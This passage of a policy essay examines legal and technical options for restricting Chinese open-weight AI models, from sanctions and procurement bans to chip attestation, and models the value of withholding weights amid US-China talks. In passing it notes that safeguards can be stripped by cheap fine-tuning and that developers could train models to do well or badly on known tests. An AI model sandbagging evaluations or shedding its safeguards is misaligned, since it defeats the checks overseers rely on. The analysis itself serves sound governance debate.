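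If OFAC sanctioned a model developer on the same terms, lawyers would have to work out whether a free download counted as a transaction with that developer. Downloaders could also point to an exemption in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using the Act to restrict imports or exports of "informational materials", such as books and films, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to materials in any format.

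It is unclear whether weights qualify as informational materials. A weights file holds information that anyone may copy, but people mostly download it to run, as they would a program. The nearest precedent is from 2020, when two federal judges blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because its users' videos were informational materials. In 2024 Congress passed a law against TikTok that did not depend on the 1977 Act, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Congress could pass a similar law against Chinese models.

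OFAC has had trouble sanctioning published software before. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide where cryptocurrency comes from, but told Americans they could still copy and publish the open-source code. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC could not block the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could change or control, because they were nobody's property. Z.ai likewise cannot control copies of GLM-5.2 on private computers. It might have a better claim to own the model through copyright, but it is doubtful that copyright covers weights.

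### The download site and its mirrors

Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress could order it to remove particular models. The 2024 TikTok law, which barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app, is a possible template. Removing a model would cause real inconvenience because many companies' software fetches models from Hugging Face automatically.

Anyone who still wanted the model could get it elsewhere. Alibaba runs a download site, ModelScope, in China, and people can also share weights directly between computers. In early 2023, Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta's takedown notices removed some copies but did not stop the model from spreading.

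File size is only a small obstacle to downloading the weights. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, which a fast home connection of one gigabit a second can download in a little over three hours. To stop such downloads, the government would have to make internet providers block foreign sites, and users could get around the block with a virtual private network.

### Cloud hosts and Commerce's supply-chain power

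Few companies own enough hardware to run the largest models, so many pay a cloud provider to run them. The provider knows who is paying and can filter or record requests, much as a closed developer does. Truth on the Market argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. A government could require them to check customers' identities and report suspected attacks, whichever country a model came from.

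It could also forbid them to offer Chinese models. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions, including imports and use, in information technology developed by companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. This power fits the purpose better than export controls do, because officials would not need to show that anything had left the United States.

Commerce's ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software stopped the company from selling it to Americans or updating it, but did not penalize people who kept using it. Most had good reason to stop anyway, because antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates. A copy of Qwen doesn't need updates, so a ban on supply alone would leave Airbnb's assistant running. Commerce would have to prohibit companies from using the model, then find out which ones were doing so.

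The 2019 order was also issued under the 1977 Act, so a company that sued could invoke the Act's exemption for informational materials. Commerce could answer that it was regulating a working part of a computer system. That answer would be more convincing for a rule against running Qwen in power stations than for a rule against downloading it.

### What the government refuses to buy

The government has the most freedom when it is the customer. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but not national security systems. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If DHS counted from July, that period ended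 before the public learned of the order in October.

Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. DHS warned that the company's servers are in China, that its app collects personal information, and that Chinese authorities could obtain what American officials type into it. None of this applies to a copy of the weights on an American server. DHS also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That would apply to such a copy, but the research DHS cited concerned flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

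*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that agencies will find it hard to track third-party products built on DeepSeek. Contractors faced a similar problem under an earlier order against the software company Acronis. National Law Review advised them to make a reasonable inquiry into what they sold and used, but noted that the government had not defined "use". A contractor could similarly be unsure whether an employee who drafts emails with DeepSeek is "using" it under a contract for unrelated work.

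Some states acted earlier. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a governor's order that barred DeepSeek from state-issued devices and from state-run wireless networks, including on personal phones.

Congress may widen the federal bans. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals from the autumn of 2026. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them, with exceptions such as security research. The Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

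These bans can change what private companies do. A software maker that wants to sell one product to both banks and federal agencies may drop Qwen everywhere rather than pay to maintain two versions. Zhou expects the strongest effect among federal suppliers and in regulated industries. But TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* notes that the DHS order is not a nationwide ban, and a company with no government customers can ignore it.

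### Labels and renamed models

An origin label would let customers decide for themselves, as long as the company applying it told the truth. Anyone can download Qwen, train it a little further and publish it under an American-sounding name. The Senate bill tries to deal with this by covering "derivative models", those substantially derived from a restricted model. As Zhou explains, the definition includes models made by:

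- fine-tuning
- distillation
- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save space
- merging several models into one

Investigators could enforce some of this. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a tester with both files can often recognise the original. Distillation is much harder to prove, because the new model has its own weights and takes only training data from the old one. If an American developer used Qwen to write 5% of its training examples, someone would have to decide whether the result was "substantially" Chinese, and they could not tell from the weights that Qwen was used.

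When a company keeps its modified model closed, outsiders can study only its answers. An independent developer worked out that Cursor's Composer 2 came from a Moonshot model, but the government cannot rely on such discoveries. The government could require suppliers to declare their models' origins and prosecute those who lie. That would work fairly well for federal contractors, who already sign such declarations, but badly for anonymous accounts on Hugging Face.

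Labels also raise a free-speech question, because the First Amendment limits what the government can force people to say. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the amendment, with California as an early test. Courts have generally been more tolerant of rules that require companies to state plain facts about a product, such as "This assistant runs on Qwen." A label warning customers that the assistant may spread Communist Party propaganda would be harder to defend.

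### Whether weights are speech

A law against publishing or downloading weights would face a more serious challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from publishing something or make them ask permission first. Foreign companies abroad cannot claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had been sent a Chinese magazine, striking down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it.

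The question is whether a file of numbers conveys ideas in the way a magazine does.

#### The encryption cases

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share the source code or the academic paper describing it, according to an essay in Lawfare. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that both were speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed about the code, two to one, but the appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

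Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The trial judge ruled against him because the programs were mainly functional. In 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

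The government relaxed its rules before any court settled the matter. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code without a licence if they told the Commerce Department where to find it. The controls had become hard to justify because good encryption was available worldwide and online shops depended on it. Activists had also got round them by printing a program's source code in a book, which was legal to export, and scanning the pages in Europe. In 2021 Commerce dropped the notification requirement for most standard encryption.

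#### Files for 3D-printed guns

A later dispute went better for the government. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol. The State Department ordered it to take them down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The company sued, and an appeals court refused to let it repost the files while the case continued, but did not decide whether they were speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued to block the release.

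In 2020 the government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's rules and made an exception to the publication exclusion. A gun file posted online still needs an export licence if someone can put it straight into a 3D printer or similar machine and make a firearm. Commerce could try to write a similar rule for weights, since it already controls one kind of published file because of what a machine can do with it. Copies of the pistol files still circulate, so the precedent is more useful against companies that publish openly than against people who already have the files.

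#### Where weights resemble source code

Like source code, weights let researchers build on one another's work. They can download a model, test it, study its weights to learn how it works, alter it and publish the result. A ban on sharing weights would interfere with scientific discussion.

But people write source code in a language that other people can read, while nobody writes a model's weights or can learn much by reading them. Lawfare's essay on Bernstein makes this distinction and treats weights as instructions for machines. Printed as a book, at one character per weight and 3,000 characters a page, Kimi K3 would fill more than 900 million pages, none of which would mean anything to a reader. In this respect, weights are closer to a 3D-printable gun file than to Snuffle's source code.

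Another Lawfare essay argues, to the contrary, that language models have a claim to be treated as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Restrictions on them would then face the strictest review. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's answers are often not messages from one person to another. For example, a chatbot may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. It accepts that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

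The reply is persuasive about a model's answers but less so about publishing a model, which people plainly do to share their work. The same difficulty appears in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, yet they also describe restrictions on open release as a prior restraint.

A court could avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies to model weights, as the Supreme Court partly did with TikTok. It assumed that the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law, then upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern was China's access to Americans' data, not what people said in their videos. A narrow rule about models that can build cyberattacks might survive in the same way. A court would be more likely to strike down a rule against every Chinese model, or one aimed at the models' political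 answers.

#### Licensing with safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. That seems sensible, since a court might strike down a system without them in the first lawsuit, perhaps after companies had relied on it for years.

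The usual model for such protections is a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship in Maryland. The Court required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court itself and prove its case there. The judge then had to rule promptly. A similar rule for weights might give the government 30 days to test a model and then require it to show a judge that publication was dangerous. Developers would know when they could publish, but testers might struggle to meet the deadline, and some of their evidence would probably be classified.

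Licensing works only before publication. If a judge decided a week after a model was uploaded that it was dangerous, the judge could order Hugging Face to remove it but could do little about copies already downloaded.

### Controls built into chips

Some researchers would control the hardware that runs models rather than the weights. Gomes proposes letting weights circulate widely while using chips to check how people use the models. A chip could contain a secret key that lets it prove, or "attest", what software it is running. Regulators could then limit the computing power available for unattested work. A chip could also run only in an approved region, or require a new licence every few months.

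Location checks are the closest to practical use. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. These checks would help BIS find smuggled chips, but they would not show whether a chip is running a hacking model or a weather forecast.

Blocking a particular model is harder. A chip could compare the file with a list of banned ones, but changing a single weight would produce a file not on the list. A looser test for similar models would have to work even when people deliberately rearranged the weights. The reliable method would be to let chips run only approved software. Whoever held the approval keys could then decide what anyone with such a chip could compute, a far greater power than control over one Chinese model. Gomes recognises that attestation raises civil-liberties problems and wants an international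 body, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee it.

Gomes's own evidence also shows why limits on computing would miss the most worrying changes. In one experiment, researchers removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. The computing this took would fall below almost any limit. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness, because people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which in practice means it uses a lot of computing.

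Millions of AI chips that people already own lack these controls, and Chinese chipmakers have no reason to add controls that Washington designs. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. Meta advertises even Muse Spark Open, which takes up about 408 gigabytes at four bits a weight, for an Apple desktop. A chip rule would have to cover expensive desktops as well as data centres to reach someone running a model like that.

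### Who would have to obey

| Tool | A large American company | A determined attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Listing | May not supply the developer, but may use its models | No effect |
| Sanctions | Could not pay the developer or sign a licence with it | No effect on copies already made |
| Supply-chain rule | Could have to stop hosting or using the model | Could ignore it |
| Government purchase ban | Must comply to sell to agencies | No effect |
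| Origin label | Must tell customers, if courts allow it | No effect |
| Removal from download sites | Would probably stop using the model | A short delay |
| Customer checks by cloud hosts | Little burden | Some effect on attackers who rent computers |
| Controls in new chips | Would affect most new data centres | Some effect, until smaller models are good enough |

A supply-chain rule would restrict large companies the most, because it could prohibit use directly. The purchase bans are legally safer and already in force for DeepSeek. If officials mainly want Chinese models out of power stations and federal software, they could probably achieve that without restricting the weights themselves or inviting a First Amendment challenge.

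Making it an offence to use a model will hardly deter an attacker who is already willing to commit a crime as serious as breaking into a bank. The best chance to interfere is when the attacker needs someone else's hardware. Running Kimi K3 takes at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which few criminals own. A cloud company might notice a customer attacking banks, at least in a country that requires it to check its customers. Attackers can avoid these checks by using stolen accounts, less careful hosts or smaller models, which keep improving.

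## Whether one country's restraint works if the other keeps publishing

If an American company withholds a dangerous model and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one two months later, most attackers are delayed by only those two months. American companies may lose foreign users for much longer. Withholding achieves more if the rival release comes late, if publication would create many new attackers, or if defenders use the delay well. An agreement with China could lengthen the delay, but Trump and Xi have so far announced talks and an alert channel, not limits on what companies publish.

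A country that withholds its models risks losing considerable influence to one that publishes. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open. Withholding models also hurts honest users. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student whom Hall interviewed, says closed developers rarely give special access to academics who study models' offensive abilities. A rival's release reduces the benefit of withholding, but it also reduces this harm. Hugging Face, for instance, used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate its July break-in.

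### Who has to wait

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the decision to withhold as a mathematical problem. A planner who cares about society as a whole has four ways to release an AI model that helps both attackers and defenders:

- keep it closed permanently
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later
- publish it immediately with safeguards
- publish it immediately with almost no safeguards

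The choice between releasing a model's weights and keeping them closed affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the model stays closed. They might steal the weights, distill the model, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers act mainly when access is cheap and easy. Defenders are spread across many organisations, some of which have few ways to get a substitute.

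Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays the same from month to month. The rate λ measures how quickly a group finds one. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 6 means two months and a rate of 1 means a year. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up, so a foreign release is only one part of the total.

The planner adds up each policy's benefits over time, subtracts the harm, and gives later years less weight. The harm has two parts: one depends on how far the adversaries' abilities exceed the defenders', and the other is the damage that opportunistic attackers do. The planner also subtracts a one-time loss for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

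Commey's main result is that keeping a model closed gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. In that case, publishing a model that is equally useful to both groups helps defenders more than adversaries. After t years, publication adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected ability, where q is the model's usefulness to that group, λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and e^(−λt) is the chance that it would still have had no substitute.

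Withholding a model's weights can still be the better policy even if adversaries can switch to another country's open models. The model might be much more useful for attack than for defence, defenders might be slow to turn access into protection, or publication might bring in many opportunistic attackers. The loss from being unable to recall the weights could also be large enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing. In a simplified version of the calculation, faster substitution by adversaries always strengthens the case for publishing, but if these other drawbacks are large enough, keeping the weights closed remains better however fast adversaries switch.

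### A rival release after two months or twelve

A simpler example, with invented dollar figures, shows why timing matters. Suppose that publishing a model would let attackers do $100 million more damage a month and bring honest users $60 million a month in benefits. Withholding it would also cost the country $150 million in lost customers and influence abroad, no matter how soon a rival released a substitute. Once the rival published, all the attackers and honest users would switch to its model.

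| Illustrative effect of withholding | Rival publishes after 2 months | Rival publishes after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented | $200 million | $1,200 million |
| Benefits lost to honest users | $120 million | $720 million |
| Customers and influence lost abroad | $150 million | $150 million |
| Net value | −$70 million | +$330 million |

Each month of withholding prevents $40 million more in damage than it costs honest users, so withholding must last almost four months to make up for the lost influence. The two-month case resembles Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day, and twelve months is longer than the average lags researchers have recently measured.

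A longer delay can make withholding worse. If honest users would gain $110 million a month from publication, withholding would cause a net loss of $170 million over two months and $270 million over twelve.

A small chance of catastrophe could justify even a short delay. If publication also created a 0.1% chance each month of an attack costing $100 billion, expected damage would rise by another $100 million a month. Withholding for two months would then be worth $130 million. This is one reason not to treat a model that could help someone make a pathogen like one that mainly makes ordinary hacking cheaper.

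American restrictions on Chinese models could raise the cost of withholding. Suppose the rival publishes after two months, but American law keeps honest users from switching to the rival's model for the rest of the year, while attackers ignore the law. Honest users then lose $720 million instead of $120 million, and withholding has a net value of −$670 million. A government that wants American companies to withhold their models therefore has reason to let defenders use foreign ones, at least for security work.

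Nobody knows the rival's release date in advance, and Commey's formula accounts for that uncertainty. If sophisticated attackers need two months on average to find a substitute, the chance that they still have none after six months is about 5%. If they need twelve months on average, the chance is about 61%.

The same difference affects a policy of giving defenders early access. Suppose the developer shares the model with selected defenders six months before publishing it, and they need about five months on average to put protections in place, which is Commey's starting assumption. The defenders have a 29% chance of finishing in time if attackers need two months on average, and a 59% chance if attackers need twelve.

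### How far to trust the model

With Commey's starting values, the best policy is to give defenders early access and then publish, slightly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. Permanent closure does worse than either, and publishing with almost no safeguards does worst. Commey also compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent closure in 18.3%, and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%.

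These percentages depend on the input ranges Commey chose, which do not come from data, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Permanent closure was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

Over the ranges tested, whether permanent closure was the best option depended more on how much opportunistic misuse publication would cause than on how quickly sophisticated adversaries could find substitutes. Closure was best in 2.5% of the input combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. It was best in 25.3% of the combinations in which adversaries found substitutes most slowly and 12.9% of those in which they found them fastest.

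The calculation probably overstates the value of withholding a model when the other country keeps publishing. It assumes that opportunistic misuse stays low for as long as the original model is closed. In the starting values, that misuse is 4% of the level under unrestricted publication. But if Moonshot publishes an equivalent model, opportunistic attackers can download that one instead.

Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. A foreign open release reaches both on the same day, so it does not by itself give adversaries a head start. Adversaries get one through theft, distillation, resold access, or laws that bar defenders from using the foreign model. Hardware also matters, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, and a state can get that many much more easily than a small hospital or an amateur hacker can.

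Commey's analysis is also limited to a single finished model, which leaves out a reason for withholding. A published American model could help Chinese developers build their next one, so publishing might lead to an earlier rival release.

### Four combinations of publishing and withholding

Either country's companies could publish or withhold their strongest models, which gives four combinations.

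| Strongest American models | Strongest Chinese models | Who gains most | Who faces more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Published | Start-ups, researchers and third countries with a choice of suppliers | Poorly defended organisations, which get no time to prepare |
| Withheld | Published | Chinese developers seeking users abroad, and third countries that want a fallback | The same organisations, but a few months later |
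| Published | Withheld | American developers seeking users abroad, and Chinese laboratories and armed forces that can copy their work | American companies that depend on a technical lead |
| Withheld | Withheld | Closed developers and the governments that can control them | Third countries that depend on foreign services |

The situation in late 2026 most resembles the second row. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold their strongest models, while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish theirs. American restraint still gives defenders a head start when a closed model is well ahead, as it did for roughly five months before Z.ai reportedly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

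If both countries published their strongest models, defenders would lose that head start unless developers gave them early access. Third countries would have the most bargaining power, because they could switch from Qwen to an American model without losing much performance. Their banks and hospitals would also face stronger attacks sooner.

If American companies published their models and Chinese companies withheld theirs, China's military could use the American models as well as China's private ones. The world came closest to this in 2023, when Meta led open publishing and Chinese laboratories built on Llama, though OpenAI already kept its strongest model closed.

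If both countries withheld their models, attackers would have to rely on older open models, stolen access or weaker models from elsewhere. The gap between closed developers' capabilities and everyone else's would probably grow. A government in Nairobi could keep running its copy of Qwen, but it would have to rent any newer leading model from a supplier that Washington or Beijing could order to end its access. France's Mistral might become the main alternative, although its models are weaker. Third countries would therefore have a strong reason to finance their own publishers of open models, which would make the two powers' restraint less effective.

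The two governments face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by publishing, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither published. If China withholds a dangerous model, an American company can win foreign users by publishing one, and a Chinese company can do the same if the United States holds back. But the comparison is imperfect because companies make most of these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to closed models, so American restraint would probably continue for some time without a promise from Beijing.

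### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two outcomes on AI: a dialogue about its risks and benefits, due to continue in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list does not mention open models.

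CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still calls it AI in its list.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is more directly relevant to open models than the incident channel is, because a test before publication can still change what happens to the weights. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said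 publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails but does not specify them. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An army could follow that rule with either open or closed models.

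### A shared threshold for dangerous models

The two countries could keep most models open and agree to withhold only those above a certain level of danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a version of this idea that is not specific to the United States and China, in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. As of July 2025, the industry had no common standard for this decision, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

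Some parts of a bilateral threshold already exist. The American Diffusion Framework and China's draft export list both used 10^26 training operations as a cut-off, and Chinese scholars have proposed tiered governance. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but it could determine which models need testing. The two governments could then agree to withhold any model that, with its safeguards removed, can attack a well-defended network by itself or give a beginner substantial help with a pathogen.

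Agreeing on the tests would be difficult. The United States might have to reveal what it knows about attacks to show China how it tests for dangerous abilities. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on a known test. The two sides could share methods and general results while keeping the exact tasks secret, but each would then have to trust the other's scores.

#### Checking compliance

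Governments would usually notice quickly if a company published a model above the threshold, because anyone could download and test it. But nobody could undo the release. A government could also break the agreement and deny it by arranging for someone to leak a model anonymously. Someone leaked Llama in 2023 without any government's help, and outsiders might not be able to tell such a leak from one a government arranged.

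Checks before publication would therefore be more useful. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing its weights, and British and American testers published their assessment during that time. An agreement could require a waiting period, perhaps of 30 days, for every model above the computing cut-off. Testers would need a version without filters and permission to fine-tune it, since anyone who downloaded the model could remove the filters and fine-tune it themselves. But DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model, and some developers would object to giving competitors a month's notice.

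Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Governments would have the same difficulty verifying promises about unpublished models. An agreement limited to publication would avoid some of this difficulty, because neither country would have to open its secret military models to inspectors, but it would also leave those models unrestricted.

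A duty to give notice of a release would be lighter for both countries than a duty to withhold the model. China's draft rules would make developers apply for a licence before publishing their most advanced models, so Beijing would know about many releases in advance. Washington could learn about some American releases through its voluntary testing framework. Each government could then warn the other, and both could give their banks and software companies time to prepare, even if the developer went ahead with the release.

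### Why each side might distrust a deal

A ban on publishing dangerous models would affect Chinese companies more, because the leading American laboratories already withhold theirs. Moonshot might lose its main advantage in foreign markets while OpenAI kept selling access. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. The United States gave them another reason for suspicion when it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

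American officials, for their part, may doubt that Chinese developers would follow a release agreement, because US security agencies accuse those developers of using false accounts to distill American models. Beijing could also support open publication while Chinese models need foreign users, then restrict it once those users depend on them. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after returning from Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Chinese officials could easily see a safety rule from the same government as a way to keep China behind.

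After the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because they might weaken American leadership, The Straits Times reports. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position constrains China little until someone proposes a rule that would stop a Chinese release.

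### The sceptics' case

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting them. He also questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful systems. On this view, withholding models mainly protects those companies' profits, and governments would do better to focus on defence.

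The argument that one country's restraint achieves little while the other keeps publishing is persuasive for models that Chinese developers have already matched, such as Amazon's Ergo. It is less persuasive for a model several months ahead of every published one, since defenders can fix many flaws in that time. But they have to use the time, and a developer that shares its closed model with no defenders does little more than postpone the same attacks.

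Sceptics also doubt that a US-China agreement would last. Developers in other countries could publish dangerous models, and better methods would let smaller companies reach the threshold with less computing power. An agreement would therefore probably only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. A year's delay could still be valuable in biology, where defences are slow to develop. For ordinary hacking tools, the harm to honest users might outweigh the harm prevented.

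Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could test each other's willingness to cooperate, without agreeing on a ban, by using the incident channel to give notice of the planned release of an unusually dangerous open model. A government that refused even to give notice could hardly be expected to withhold the weights.
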